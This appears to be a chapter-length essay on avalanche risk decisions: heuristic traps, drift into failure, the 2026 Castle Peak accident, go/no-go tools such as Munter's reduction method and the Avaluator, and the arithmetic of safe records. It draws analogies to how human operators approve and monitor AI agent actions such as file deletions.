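People answering a questionnaire face no consequences for their choices. Hetland and colleagues note that people are poor at predicting how they will feel and act in a situation unlike their present one, and that the wish to think well of themselves affects how they remember past choices. A respondent at a computer is warm and has not just climbed for three hours towards the slope. If commitment works mainly through effort already made, telling respondents that "you are committed" may reproduce little of its effect.

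Records of actual tours at first seem to show something different. In the winter of 2013–14, researchers began asking skiers and snowboarders to record their routes with a phone app and fill in a survey afterwards. According to High Country News, more than 400 people in North America and Europe sent in over 1,000 tracks in two seasons. In the early results, experts skied similarly steep slopes whether the forecast danger was Moderate, Considerable or High, though they changed their plans a little when it was higher, for instance by avoiding slopes that faced north-east.

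In the vignettes, by contrast, the step from High to Moderate raised the stated likelihood by more than two points out of seven. The two findings can both be true, because the recordings, like accident files, omit people who decided not to go. A skier can also respond to a forecast by choosing a different side of the mountain at the same steepness. Still, the tracks show that a person's answer about one imagined slope is a poor guide to a whole day's route, although they came only from volunteers willing to share them.

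This problem is easier to solve for permission prompts. Software can record what the operator approved, what the action would have affected and how long the operator took to answer, including the many times nothing went wrong. A survey asking operators how carefully they read prompts would have the same weakness as the avalanche vignettes, and would be harder to justify because software can record what operators actually do.

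### How much research there is

Hetland and colleagues screened almost 13,000 articles for a scoping review of research up to the end of 2022, and kept 70 peer-reviewed papers on human decisions in avalanche terrain. Only three used random sampling. Fifty used convenience samples, recruiting people who were easy to reach, often through avalanche organisations or social media. People recruited this way tend to care about avalanche safety already, and those who care most are the most likely to finish the questionnaire, so the findings may not hold for everyone at risk.

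Eleven of the 70 papers in the review deal with biases and decision errors, and several of those are theoretical or discuss teaching. Two vignette experiments are little evidence for a framework that so many courses rely on. The review found no paper that assessed the quality of avalanche teaching or how to improve it. It describes what researchers have studied without combining their results, so it gives no overall estimate of any trap's strength. It also excluded 81 conference papers because their quality varied too much. McCammon's 2002 paper, which introduced the traps, came out at the same conference.

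Researchers can fill some of the gaps. The review lists a 2015 Swiss study that compared accident data with a base rate of how often people used the terrain. It also lists a 2016 study of group size, whose results favoured small groups. Observers can count terrain use and group size, but commitment and deference to a leader are harder to count from a distance. No published study appears to have randomly varied the traps on real tours.

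Experiments of that kind would have to avoid luring people onto dangerous snow, but they would be much easier to run safely with software. A company could give operators a copy of a system with nothing valuable in it, vary whether a command looks familiar, and see who notices that the command's target has changed.

### McCammon's move from traps to drift

McCammon's more recent work also starts from accidents. McCammon and McNeil classified the parties in 240 fatal accidents by how they dealt with the hazard. Of these parties, 56% were managing risk, as shown by education, precautions or rescue skills. Another 13% knew about the hazard but did nothing evident about it, 11% seemed unaware of it, and the records were too thin to classify the other 21%.

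The share of parties managing risk had been rising since the 1990s, and many of the accidents looked like failed attempts to manage it. Some parties had discussed avoiding steep slopes but ended up on one anyway. The traps might explain this, but so might a navigation error or a vague plan. McCammon and McNeil had too little information on the parties' planning to tell which.

The base-rate problem also applies here. Avalanche education grew over the same period as the rise in risk-managing victims, so the rise does not show that such parties run more risk than others. McCammon and McNeil also report that they found no accident in which the party had followed all the standard safety advice without error, which they take as support for the view that the advice saves lives. This would be strong evidence if most parties that avoid accidents followed all the advice. But if hardly any party does,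 we would expect to find no such party among the accidents even if the advice were useless. McCammon and McNeil describe their results as preliminary and acknowledge the gaps and biases in accident reports.

A year later, McCammon (2025) questioned the approach itself in *Beyond decision making*, a talk to people who manage risk on wilderness trips. He suggested that "Why didn't they make a better decision?" may be the wrong question, and proposed asking why the action made sense at the time. More than 200 biases are known, he noted, and teachers have no agreed curriculum for them. Evidence on whether such teaching works is inconclusive, and some indirect evidence suggests that it backfires.

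Instead of listing traps, the talk described drift into failure, an idea from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's 1997 work. As people's goals grow and they look for ways to save time and effort, they move towards the limit of what is safe, in steps so small that no single one feels like taking a big risk. A skier who has dug a snow pit on the same slope five times and found nothing worrying might skip it the sixth time. The next month, the skier tries a steeper line without a pit, because going without one is now normal. The choice that leads to the accident differs only slightly from the one before it.

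An operator could drift in much the same way. They might approve each deletion separately at first, then grant a standing permission for one temporary folder, then widen it because the agent keeps stopping for approval at a neighboring folder. A study that examined only the final approval might not find a bad decision there, because the operator had given up most of the safety margin weeks earlier.

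McCammon also distinguished known risks, which people can monitor and often measure, from emergent risks, which arise when several things interact and give only weak signals. His examples include a danger that one person saw but didn't mention, and a concern that someone raised but the others dismissed. In his scheme, checklists suit known risks, while emergent risks require people to notice when events differ from what they expected and adapt. He advised groups to discuss these differences after every trip, including successful ones.

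The talk presented drift as a model but did not test it. Drift also shares a weakness with the traps, because anyone who looks back from an accident can find a series of small steps leading to it. A test would follow parties over many trips and check whether their safety margins shrink, and whether they shrink more among parties that later have accidents. Few skiers keep such records, but companies that use agents could easily keep them and look for permissions that widen over time, long before anything goes wrong.

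McCammon argued that recreational skiers won't follow safety policies or accept fines for breaking rules, so a teacher can only give them knowledge and skills. This difficulty applies less to operators, because a company can change what they are able to approve.

### The Castle Peak avalanche

On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California's Sierra Nevada killed nine people on a guided ski trip, three of them guides. KQED's *All 9 Tahoe Avalanche Victims Identified and Bodies Recovered* (2026) called it the deadliest in the state's modern history. SnowBrains' *Mountain Guide's Final Breakdown of the February 17, 2026, Lake Tahoe Avalanche* (2026) featured a certified guide's explanation of the accident, which covered "the human factor traps" as well as the snowpack and the choice of route.

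Baron (2026), in *Deadly Tahoe-area avalanche was probably triggered either by the ski party*, reported that the cause of the slide might never be known. Baron later wrote that the official report found the group had crossed slide-prone terrain close together despite a warning that avalanches were expected. A guide and a client who had dropped back because of a faulty ski binding escaped. According to 2 News' *California Avalanche* (2026), the investigation also found that safer routes were available and that the group's size had raised the risk. The report did not assign blame.

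The clients' trust in their guides could be an expert halo, and the group's decision to press on in bad conditions could be commitment, but the accident can also be explained without either trap. In August the guiding company, Blackbird Mountain Guides, released a preliminary report by the avalanche consultant Don Sharaf, based on GPS tracks, weather data and interviews. According to the summary of the report in *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche* (Gegan, 2026), the group tried repeatedly to reach ground farther from the avalanche's path but met a creek it couldn't cross. An alternative route ran through private land whose owners were known for pursuing trespassers. Sharaf thought the skiers were close together most likely because the guides did not recognise that they were in an avalanche path.

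The company had an obvious interest in how people understood the accident, and Sharaf's explanation is itself a reconstruction after the event. But if it is right, the guides never noticed the danger on that particular slope, so they had no warning about it to rationalize away. In that case, a map marking the avalanche path would have helped them more than a lesson on resisting commitment.

California's workplace safety agency fined Blackbird Mountain Guides $151,300 for seven alleged violations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Blackbird Mountain Guides faces $150K in fines connected with deadly Castle Peak avalanche* (2026). The largest fine, $81,000, concerned travel in avalanche terrain when the danger rating was High. Anyone could check that charge against the day's forecast without knowing what the guides were thinking.

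## Go/no-go tools for avalanche terrain: how they work and whether they prevent accidents

Go/no-go tools rely mostly on facts, such as the day's danger rating, that a skier can check before a trip as easily as an inspector can after an accident. The user answers a fixed set of questions about the forecast, the terrain and the snow, and a formula or a count turns the answers into a recommendation to go ahead or turn back. The same answers give the same recommendation, however keen the party is to reach the summit.

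Knowing the danger signs may not be enough without such a threshold. In *Decision Making in Avalanche Terrain*, Gruber retells a story about an avalanche workshop held in very unstable snow. The instructor chose a goal that he knew the group could not reach safely. At the last safe spot, everyone ate lunch and discussed the signs of instability in detail. The group then continued uphill until the last person in line noticed that the instructor was not following. They had all the evidence they needed, but apparently no rule for when it meant turning round.

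### Munter's reduction method

Werner Munter, a Swiss mountain guide, began to develop the first decision aids of this kind for skiers in the 1980s, according to *Avalanche decision-making frameworks* (Landrø, Pfuhl and colleagues). In *Reduktionsmethode* (2001), Munter recalled that he had caused a stir ten years earlier by claiming that people could estimate the risk on a slope within minutes, using simple multiplication and without examining the snowpack.

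The calculation starts with a number for the day's danger rating, the danger potential. It is 2 at Low, 4 at Moderate and 8 at Considerable, so it doubles with each level. At High, Munter restricts people to slopes of less than 30 degrees. At the lower levels, the party looks for reduction factors, which are precautions or features of the slope that lower the risk, and works out

remaining risk = danger potential ÷ (product of the reduction factors).

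The party may go if the remaining risk is at most 1.

| Group | Condition | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness | Steepest part is 35–39° | 2 |
| | Steepest part is about 35° | 3 |
| | Steepest part is 30–34° | 4 |
| Direction | Slope does not face between north-west and north-east | 2 |
| | Slope does not face the northern half of the compass | 3 |
| | Slope lies outside the directions and elevations that the forecast names as critical | 4 |
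| Traffic | People ski the slope constantly | 2 |
| Party | Large party, keeping its distances | 2 |
| | Two to four people | 2 |
| | Two to four people, keeping their distances | 3 |

A party can use only one factor from each group, and it multiplies together the factors it takes from different groups. Keeping distances means staying at least ten metres apart on the way up and farther apart on the way down. When the danger level is Considerable, the party must use one of the steepness factors, which rules out slopes of 40 degrees or more. The factors for direction and traffic don't apply in wet snow.

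Munter's worst case is a large party, bunched together, on a rarely skied, north-facing 40-degree slope when the avalanche danger is rated Considerable. No reduction factor applies, so the remaining risk is 8.

Munter's method counts frequent tracks as a safety factor that halves the remaining risk. Landrø and colleagues explain that when people ski a slope during or directly after every snowfall, they disturb the weak layers, and the heavily tracked part becomes more stable than the snow beside it. This doesn't work when the weak layer is deep and long-lasting, or when the snow is very wet. The method thus offers a way to handle a trap cue that carries some real information, by giving it a fixed weight that other evidence can outweigh. When the avalanche danger level is Considerable, frequent tracks alone still leave a remaining risk of 4.

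Munter sought the best balance between risk and the tours people had to give up, rather than the fewest possible accidents. By his count, more than 70% of avalanche victims had been in situations with a remaining risk above 1. He estimated that people who kept to that limit would still suffer one avalanche death per 100,000 tours, about the same risk as a summer mountain hike.

### Obvious Clues and the NivoTest

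McCammon's Obvious Clues method only requires counting how many of seven clues are present. The clues are essentially the seven danger signs of his exposure score. Up to two clues mean normal caution, three or four mean extra caution, and five or more mean the party should not go.

The NivoTest, which Bolognesi introduced in 2000, has 25 weighted yes/no questions and does not require an avalanche forecast. Uttl, McDouall and colleagues list all the questions in *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context*. The two heaviest factors, very deep snow and the presence of cornices or pillows of windblown snow, add five points each. An avalanche the same day, slopes of 30 degrees or more and a route without safe places to stop each add four points. Rain, heavy snowfall, drifting snow, poor visibility, moderately deep snow and a weak layer inside the snowpack each add three.

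Five questions concern the party and add one point each: weak technique, poor fitness, missing rescue equipment, no rescue training, and a group of fewer than three or more than five. A total above 22 means the route is hazardous. Bolognesi derived the weights of the first 20 questions from more than 7,000 cases and based the five about the party on his own experience. A route with little traffic adds one point, so traffic matters much less here than in Munter's method.

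### One slope, three answers

Suppose three trained and well-equipped friends want to climb and ski a little-used, north-facing slope of 37 degrees. They will keep ten metres apart on the way up and more on the way down. The avalanche danger rating is Considerable. Yesterday 25 centimetres of snow fell, the wind formed pillows of drifted snow, and their boots sink in 30 centimetres. The slope is a known avalanche path and ends above a cliff. The day is cold and clear, there are safe places to stop, and the friends have seen no fresh avalanches or cracks.

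With Munter's method, they multiply a factor of 2 for steepness by 3 for being a small party that stays spread out. The remaining risk is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, so they should not go. With Obvious Clues, they count the new snow, the path, the cliff and the danger rating. That makes four, so they may go with extra caution. In the NivoTest, they add 3 points for snowfall, 3 for drifting, 3 for deep snow, 5 for the pillows, 4 for steepness, 1 for the cliff and 1 for the unfrequented route. The total is 20, under the limit.

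| Situation | Munter (limit 1) | Obvious Clues (limit 4) | NivoTest (limit 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.33: no | 4: yes | 20: yes |
| People ski the slope constantly | 0.67: yes | 4: yes | 19: yes |
| The snow cracks underfoot | 1.33: no | 5: no | 21: yes |
| Thick fog comes in | 1.33: no | 4: yes | 23: no |

Each change reverses the answer of a different tool, so a party that dislikes one recommendation could find another tool that permits the trip. The tools also disagreed when Uttl and colleagues applied several of them to more than 1,000 American and Canadian accidents. The go/no-go results of Obvious Clues and the NivoTest correlated at only 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Obvious Clues and a beginners' version of Munter's method, which uses only the danger rating and the steepness, correlated at 0.14. The underlying scores agreed better, at 0.64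 for Obvious Clues and the NivoTest, because reducing a score to yes or no exaggerates small differences near the limit.

### Deciding at home and again on the slope

In the winter of 2003, 29 people died in avalanches in western Canada, almost twice the usual number. The Canadian Avalanche Association then began a project to develop a tool for amateurs, at a cost of more than $600,000. *The Avaluator*, by Haegeli, McCammon and colleagues (2006), describes the resulting waterproof card, which has a different tool on each side.

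The front of the card is a chart for use at home. It combines the danger rating with a rating of the trip's terrain as simple, challenging or complex. More than thirty Canadian experts helped decide which combinations should be green, yellow or red. Green trips suit people with limited experience, yellow ones require advanced skills, and red ones call for professional guidance. The back has the Obvious Clues list, which the party uses in the field before entering a slope.

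The two stages use different kinds of information. A forecast region in western Canada could cover 30,000 square kilometres, and researchers' local danger ratings matched the regional rating only about 57% to 64% of the time. The regional rating is therefore more useful for choosing a trip than for judging one slope. The design loosely follows Munter's "3×3" scheme. Gruber explains that in this scheme a party examines the conditions, the terrain and the people three times: at home, at the start of the tour and at each critical slope.

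Planning at home also lets people decide before they have put effort into reaching a goal. Professional guides plan this way every day. *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding* (Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues, 2025) examines a Canadian helicopter-skiing lodge where guides meet each morning to color-code a list of ski runs. Green runs are open, yellow runs are open if a stated condition holds, and red runs are closed. Black marks runs that the guides did not consider, sometimes because they knew too little about them. The meeting helps to limit the influence of emotion and time pressure in the field. Three statistical models reproduced between 85% and 93% of about 20,000 of these decisions, so the guides' choices follow regular patterns, but a model that copies those choices also repeats any mistakes in them.

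Haegeli and colleagues measured the Avaluator by its prevention value, the share of past accidents that would not have happened if the victims had obeyed the tool. Keeping to green trips would have prevented about 75% of accidents, and allowing yellow trips as well would have prevented 36%. On the slope, a limit of two clues would have prevented 90% of accidents, and a limit of four would have prevented 47%. The designers stressed that the card cannot predict avalanches. A prevention value describes how common a combination of signs was in past accidents, not how likely the slope in front of the party is to slide.

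The designers let users choose their own limit because they expected people who enjoy risk to reject a preset one. This may have made the card more acceptable, but it weakens one of the main advantages of a go/no-go tool, since a party eager to ski a slope can raise its limit on the spot. The card has no questions about goals, leaders or familiarity. The designers hoped that a structured decision would make people less vulnerable to these influences, but they had not tested this.

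Tools also differ in how they treat unknown answers. In Obvious Clues, a sign that nobody looked for adds nothing to the score, the same as an absent sign, so a careless party gets a lower score. Floyer and Bender's *The Dangerator* takes the opposite approach for areas without a forecast, where people could not otherwise use the Avaluator. The user starts with a danger rating of Considerable and raises it to High if there is heavy loading or critical warming. The user may lower it to Moderate only after establishing that there has been no recent loading, no slab avalanche and no sign of a persistent weak layer. If any of these is unknown, the rating stays at Considerable. In a test at one mountain pass during the winter of 2017–18, the result was at least as high as the official rating on 90% to 93% of days, but the method often overestimated the danger early and late in the season.

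### Testing the tools on past accidents

McCammon and Hägeli (2004), in *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States*, compared Obvious Clues with four European tools: the reduction method, the NivoTest, and two relatives of Munter's method, Stop-or-Go and the SnowCard. They applied each tool to 33 years of American accidents and scored it on prevention value, ease of use and mobility (how much terrain it leaves open). Obvious Clues, a simple count of clues, had the best combined score in the most cases. *Automated Avalanche Risk Rating of Backcountry Ski Routes*, by Schmudlach and Köhler, gives the study's prevention values as 65% to 82%.

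The tools would have prevented about the same share of accidents among trained and untrained parties. Most did poorly when the danger was rated Low or Moderate, and about a fifth of all accidents happened at those ratings. In Munter's formula, for example, the danger potential at Low is only 2, and any party of two to four people already has a reduction factor of 2, so it may ski a slope of any steepness. A tool that depends heavily on the danger rating offers little protection on a slope that is much more dangerous than the rest of its region.

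In 2012, Uttl and colleagues, psychologists at Mount Royal University, rejected these prevention values. The fuller 2005 version of the comparison started with 751 accidents, but for each tool, McCammon and Hägeli dropped the accidents whose reports lacked information the tool required. This left 252 for Obvious Clues, 229 for the reduction method and 115, or 15%, for the NivoTest, so they tested each tool on a different set of accidents.

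Dropping incomplete reports can inflate the results. People writing up an accident will probably mention cracking snow but will seldom note its absence. Removing reports that don't mention cracks therefore removes mostly accidents without cracks, and the remaining accidents have unusually many danger signs. Uttl and colleagues argued from several earlier analyses that when a report omits one of the obvious clues, the clue was usually absent.

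They recalculated the prevention values on that assumption. It makes no sense for facts such as steepness, since every slope has an angle even if no one recorded it. So for two of the tools, they also filled such gaps with values drawn at random from those reported in other accidents.

| Tool | Missing information counts as absent | Gaps filled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious Clues (first Avaluator) | 14% | – |
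| Second Avaluator | 17% | 35% |
| NivoTest | 17% | – |
| Munter's method for beginners | – | 75% |

The value for Obvious Clues had been 77% in the earlier comparison, and missing data alone cannot explain a fall to 14%. If 77% of the 252 complete records exceeded the limit, those 194 accidents would be 26% of all 751, even if none of the incomplete records exceeded it. The limits may also have differed. The 14% is for a limit of four clues, for which Haegeli and colleagues had reported only 47%. If 47% of the 252 complete records exceeded that limit, they would make up about 16% of the 751, which is close to 14%.

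With a limit of four clues, the card would probably have ruled out the slope in 14% to 47% of the accidents. Counting every unrecorded clue as absent probably underestimates the tool, because a party on the slope can notice clues that never reached a report. But even at the high end of that range, more than half of the accidents happened on slopes where the card would have allowed the party to go. This fits McCammon's own records, in which the average accident had only about 3.3 clues.

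The second Avaluator (Haegeli, 2010) replaced the Obvious Clues list with a longer one that includes steepness, slope shape and persistent weak layers. Uttl and colleagues considered the NivoTest the most comprehensive and reliable of the tools, but by "reliable" they meant its qualities as a psychological measure. In their table, the NivoTest's prevention value was no higher than the second Avaluator's.

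### Seven coins

Uttl and two co-authors had already raised a more basic objection in 2010 with a mock tool called 7CF ("seven coin flips"). Before crossing a slope, the user tosses seven coins and turns back if more than four land heads. Uttl's team reported that 7CF prevented as many accidents as Obvious Clues.

Seven coin tosses have 128 equally likely results, and 29 of them have five or more heads (21 with five, 7 with six and 1 with seven). The coins would have stopped about 23% of the victims, more than the 14% for Obvious Clues. Because they cancel trips at random, they would also have stopped about 23% of the parties that came home safely. Any tool that keeps people off some slopes will prevent some accidents, so a prevention value means little without the number of safe trips the tool would have stopped.

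The relative-risk formula from the discussion of base rates can also compare the trips a tool rules out with those it allows, where *a* is the prevention value and *b* is the share of all trips the tool rules out. For the coins, the two are equal and the ratio is 1. If Obvious Clues prevents 14% of accidents and rules out 2% of trips, the ratio is about 8, and the tool identifies dangerous trips well. If it rules out 14% of trips, it does no better than the coins, and if it rules out 30%, it does worse. The accident records that both sides used contain no safe trips, so they can't show what share of trips the tool rules out. The coin test doesn't show that Obvious Clues is useless, but it does show that prevention values alone are poor evidence for a tool, which would apply equally to a checklist for agents.

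McCammon and Hägeli's mobility measure only partly fills this gap, because a tool may rule out a large area that hardly anyone visits or a small one that everybody uses. The beginners' version of Munter's method had by far the highest value in Uttl and colleagues' table, at 75%, but they warned that in Canada it would keep people out of all avalanche terrain for most of the winter.

Munter made an early estimate, using figures from the German Alpine Club's tour programme, that a looser set of limits would rule out about 1% of planned tours and prevent about 40% of avalanche deaths. If those figures are right, the limits identify dangerous tours extremely well, though he warned that these limits left almost no margin for error.

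### Tests that include safe trips

Skiers who record their tours by GPS have since provided much of the missing information. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, compared 784 Swiss accidents with more than two million points along tours from the same 14 winters. They could then divide the number of accidents by the amount of travel under the same conditions.

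In the Swiss data, the risk rose about fourfold from Low to Moderate and again from Moderate to Considerable. Munter had assumed that the danger doubles with each level. His figure describes how many places are unstable, while the Swiss one describes accidents among people who had already adapted their plans to the forecast. Adapting should make the rise smaller, so Munter's doubling is probably too low.

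If the danger potential were 4 at Moderate and 16 at Considerable, the three friends would have a remaining risk of 1.33 even on a constantly skied slope, and Munter's method would no longer allow the trip. Researchers would have to remeasure the reduction factors before anyone could use these values.

At Moderate and Considerable danger levels, the risk was nearly six times as high on slopes in the directions and elevations that the forecast named as critical, whereas Munter had assumed a factor of four. *Avalanche risk recalculated* (Accola, 2022) reports that north-facing slopes were only about twice as risky as south-facing ones, a smaller difference than is commonly thought. Accident counts alone make the difference look larger because more people ski north-facing slopes.

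Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues (2024) then compared whole tools in *Improving Avalanche Risk Assessment for Backcountry Ski Tours*, using a larger set of such data. The set covered 1,250 accidents and 8,558 safe tours totalling 57,800 kilometres. They believed they were the first to compare tools of this kind on both accidents prevented and freedom of movement.

The four tools were Munter's method, the graphical reduction method, the quantitative reduction method and SLABS. The graphical reduction method is a Swiss chart that combines the danger level with the steepness of the slope. The quantitative reduction method and SLABS are newer, and their developers derived them from both accidents and GPS tracks. SLABS uses the danger level and the slope's steepness, elevation and direction.

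Degraeuwe and colleagues compared the tools using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen accident location as more dangerous than a randomly chosen point from a safe tour, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1.

| Tool | AUC, all terrain | AUC, avalanche terrain only |
|---|---|---|
| Munter's reduction method | 0.858 | 0.812 |
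| Graphical reduction method | 0.873 | 0.834 |
| Quantitative reduction method | 0.926 | 0.870 |
| SLABS | 0.943 | 0.895 |

All four therefore do far better than chance. A skier who kept to what the graphical method rates as slight risk would avoid 84% of the accident locations and give up 13% of the points on the safe tours. By the same relative-risk formula, the places the method rules out are about 35 times as risky as those it allows. Touring only when the danger is Low would prevent about 95% of accidents, but it would also rule out about three quarters of all tours.

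According to PowderGuide's *The quantitative reduction method (QRM)*, half of the accidents occur on 2% of the distance people travel. Avoiding that 2% may mean giving up many more than 2% of tours, though, because the only route to a summit may cross a single dangerous passage.

The newer tools had an advantage in this comparison because Degraeuwe and colleagues fitted SLABS to the same accidents and tours on which they tested it, and the quantitative method came from an earlier version of the same data. The results for the two older tools are a fairer test. The tracks also came from people who chose to share them and covered only about 0.05% of ski touring in Switzerland. Software calculated each steepness value from a precise terrain model, whereas a skier with a map will make mistakes.

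The comparison did not include Obvious Clues or the NivoTest. Both require observations such as cracking snow, which a GPS track does not record. The tool behind the 14% figure has therefore still not been tested against safe trips.

These results also don't show that giving people a tool reduces accidents. Showing that would require comparing similar skiers with and without the tool, and McCammon remarked in 2025 that such tools are rarely evaluated. Uttl and three co-authors reported in a 2009 trend analysis that the Avaluator had not reduced the number of accidents in Canada. This is weak evidence against the card, which had been available for about three winters. A change in the number of skiers could hide an effect, and the card can't help people who don't use it.

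Low use is a problem. *Avalanche decision-making frameworks*, by Landrø, Hetland and colleagues, cites a study from the Alps that found little use of decision aids among the amateurs they were meant for, and a later study in which none of the groups interviewed formally used any published tool.

One response is to do the calculation for people. The Swiss website Skitourenguru, which Schmudlach runs, started in 2015 by rating 625 popular routes twice a day with a version of the graphical method. Schmudlach and Köhler reported that most visitors clicked on routes rated low-risk, though clicking on a route doesn't mean skiing it. They also conceded that the graphical method had a weak scientific basis and that the site might attract novices to terrain beyond their ability.

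### What experts do, and what novices need

Landrø and colleagues surveyed 100 experts in 2018, mostly guides, forecasters and rescue or avalanche control workers from Europe and North America. On average, they had 28 years of experience and spent 50 days a year touring. The survey listed 53 factors to consider, such as recent avalanches, the type of weak layer and the party's fitness. The experts said they used 38 of these factors on average, and 81 of the 100 used more than 33, while no tool in the survey included more than 31.

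The factors that experts used matched those in the tools by 56% to 73%, depending on the tool. These figures measure overlap in the factors considered, not how often an expert and a tool would reach the same decision. The overlap isn't impressive, since someone who picked 38 of the 53 factors at random would include about 72% of any tool's list on average. Only 18 experts used the combination of danger level and steepness, which is central to Munter's method and related methods.

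Few experts used the tools they knew. Nine of the 68 who knew the reduction method used it, as did 10 of the 61 who knew the second Avaluator and one of the 27 who knew the NivoTest. The exception was a procedure for testing weak layers on the spot, used by 34 of the 44 who knew it. About 29% of the experts said the tools oversimplified or did not fit how they made decisions, 24% found them too limiting, and 18% thought they stopped people from thinking for themselves.

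These answers are self-reported, and experts may tick more factors on a list of 53 than they would think of in the field. Expert practice is also not proof of good judgment. An avalanche had caught 83 of the experts or someone in their group at least once, although this is less surprising after more than a thousand days of touring. The number of accidents was not clearly related to the number of factors they used. Of the experts, 39% said their method depended on the situation, with a rule of thumb for familiar ones and careful analysis for unfamiliar ones. If McCammon is right about familiarity, it is risky to analyze familiar situations less carefully.

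A novice cannot copy the experts' method. A question about a weak layer's grain size doesn't help someone who can't recognise the layer, and Landrø and colleagues point out that beginners are already busy with skiing, finding the way and keeping warm. The researchers found it troubling that some experts considered even the existing tools too complicated.

A tool can be accurate with only a few factors. SLABS separates accident locations from safe ones well with four inputs, while nobody has tested the experts' 38 factors against safe trips in the same way. A tool for novices should therefore have a few questions that they can answer correctly, and its designers should judge it by how many accidents and safe trips it would have stopped, more than by how closely it resembles expert practice. But novices may be slow to adopt a tool that their teachers don't use, and few of the experts taught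 the tools they knew.

Designers also disagree about whether novices should keep relying on the tools as they improve. Haegeli and colleagues expected people to gradually replace the rules with their own knowledge. Munter wanted them to keep using the reduction method to check decisions reached by other means. McCammon's accident records favour Munter's approach, because victims with advanced training had accepted about as many danger signs as those with none.

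## How much a record of safe runs proves

People tend to stop using a safety tool after a long time without an accident. A skier with ten accident-free winters starts to rely on instinct, and an operator whose agent has finished 200 jobs without harm may grant it a standing permission. Whether the record justifies that trust depends partly on arithmetic.

### Ten winters without an avalanche

Ebert and Photopoulou (2013), in *Bayes' beacon*, asked how much a record without avalanches shows about a skier's competence. Their model follows skiers for ten years. Ingo has no avalanche training, but he heeds the forecast and stays home when the danger is High or Extreme. Connie goes out in the same conditions and trains for five years. Each tours 30 days a year and comes to five avalanche slopes a day, so over the ten years each decides 1,500 times whether to cross or turn back.

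In the model, a slope's chance of being ready to slide is 1 in 100,000 at Low, 1 in 10,000 at Moderate and 1 in 1,000 at Considerable. Ingo effectively decides by coin toss, so he takes on half of this risk. Connie improves until she takes on only a fifth.

In 2018, Ebert, Photopoulou and Ian Durbach corrected an error in the paper's computer code. Under the original assumptions, they now estimate that Ingo, who is untrained, has about a 28% chance of triggering an avalanche within ten years, and Connie, who is competent, has about a 12% chance. Training cuts the risk by more than half, but about 72 out of 100 untrained skiers still get through the decade without triggering an avalanche, compared with about 88 out of 100 competent ones.

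Suppose you meet a skier with ten clean years and have no idea beforehand whether they are more like Ingo or Connie. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written as

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if competent ÷ chance of the evidence if not).

The odds that the skier is competent start at 1 to 1, and the evidence multiplies them by 0.88 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.22. This raises the probability of competence from 50% to 55%. At that rate, it would take more than a century without an avalanche for the odds to reach 10 to 1.

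An accident is stronger evidence. Ebert and Photopoulou imagine a skier who is 80% confident of being competent and then triggers an avalanche. With the corrected figures, that confidence should fall to about 63%. The skier is still more likely competent than not, because competent skiers trigger avalanches too.

Ebert and Photopoulou acknowledge that their inputs are mostly guesses, and the corrected risks look high compared with survey data from Davos, Switzerland, which suggested one death per 70,000 days of touring. If one in ten people caught in an avalanche dies, that rate means about 4% of skiers would get caught over 300 days. The correction also ends with a simpler formula, whose suggested inputs give about 7% for untrained skiers and 4% for competent ones, close to the uncorrected figures.

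This uncertainty hardly affects the main result. At the lower risks, a clean decade raises confidence only from 50% to 51%, because almost everyone has one. Even if training removed the danger completely and 72% of untrained skiers had a clean decade, having one would raise confidence only to 58%.

Ebert and Photopoulou accept that people need experience to acquire skill, but they object to treating survival as proof of that skill. People like to find reasons for what happens to them, so a skier who has been lucky for ten years may attribute it to good judgment. Ebert and Photopoulou connect this mistake with McCammon's expert halo, because a group may follow the person with the longest clean record.

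### What a run of successes rules out

The same reasoning gives a limit on how dangerous an agent could be after a number of safe runs. Let *p* be the chance that a run causes serious harm, and suppose that it is the same for every run and that the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single run is safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row are safe is

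(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a long safe record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5% and ask how large *p* could be before a record this good would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

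| Safe runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 200 safe runs, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or one run in 67. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't rule out any rate below 1.5%.

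Whether 1.5% is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. An operator could accept it for an agent that sometimes wastes ten minutes of work. For a deletion that could destroy a company's customer records, even a bound of 0.1% allows a large average loss. If losing the records would cost a million dollars, a 0.1% failure rate means an average loss of $1,000 per run, far more than the cost of checking a backup.

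### Which runs count

The calculation only works if *n* counts only runs in which the harm could have happened. If only five of the 200 runs included an irreversible action, then *n* is 5 for irreversible actions, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 45%. The other 195 runs show that the agent can edit files and run tests, but they provide little direct evidence about deletions.

Records of ordinary agent work will often contain too few irreversible actions to prove much about them. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers, an operator would need about 37,000 actions to collect the 299 irreversible ones that bring the bound down to 1%. Those 299 would also have to be similar, because sending 299 emails safely doesn't show that an agent can safely drop a database table.

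Runs that closely resemble each other also add less evidence than the same number of varied runs. Suppose the 200 runs came in 20 batches of ten, and each batch repeated one command on one folder. If each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the operator has only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 14%. This is common with software, because the same input in the same environment tends to give the same result. Failure may depend on something that never varied during the trials, such as whether a shared drive was connected.

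A run also counts as safe only if it did no damage, including damage nobody has found yet. If operators notice only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 200 apparently safe runs is about 3%. An agent that deletes the wrong archive in March may have a clean record until someone needs the archive in December.

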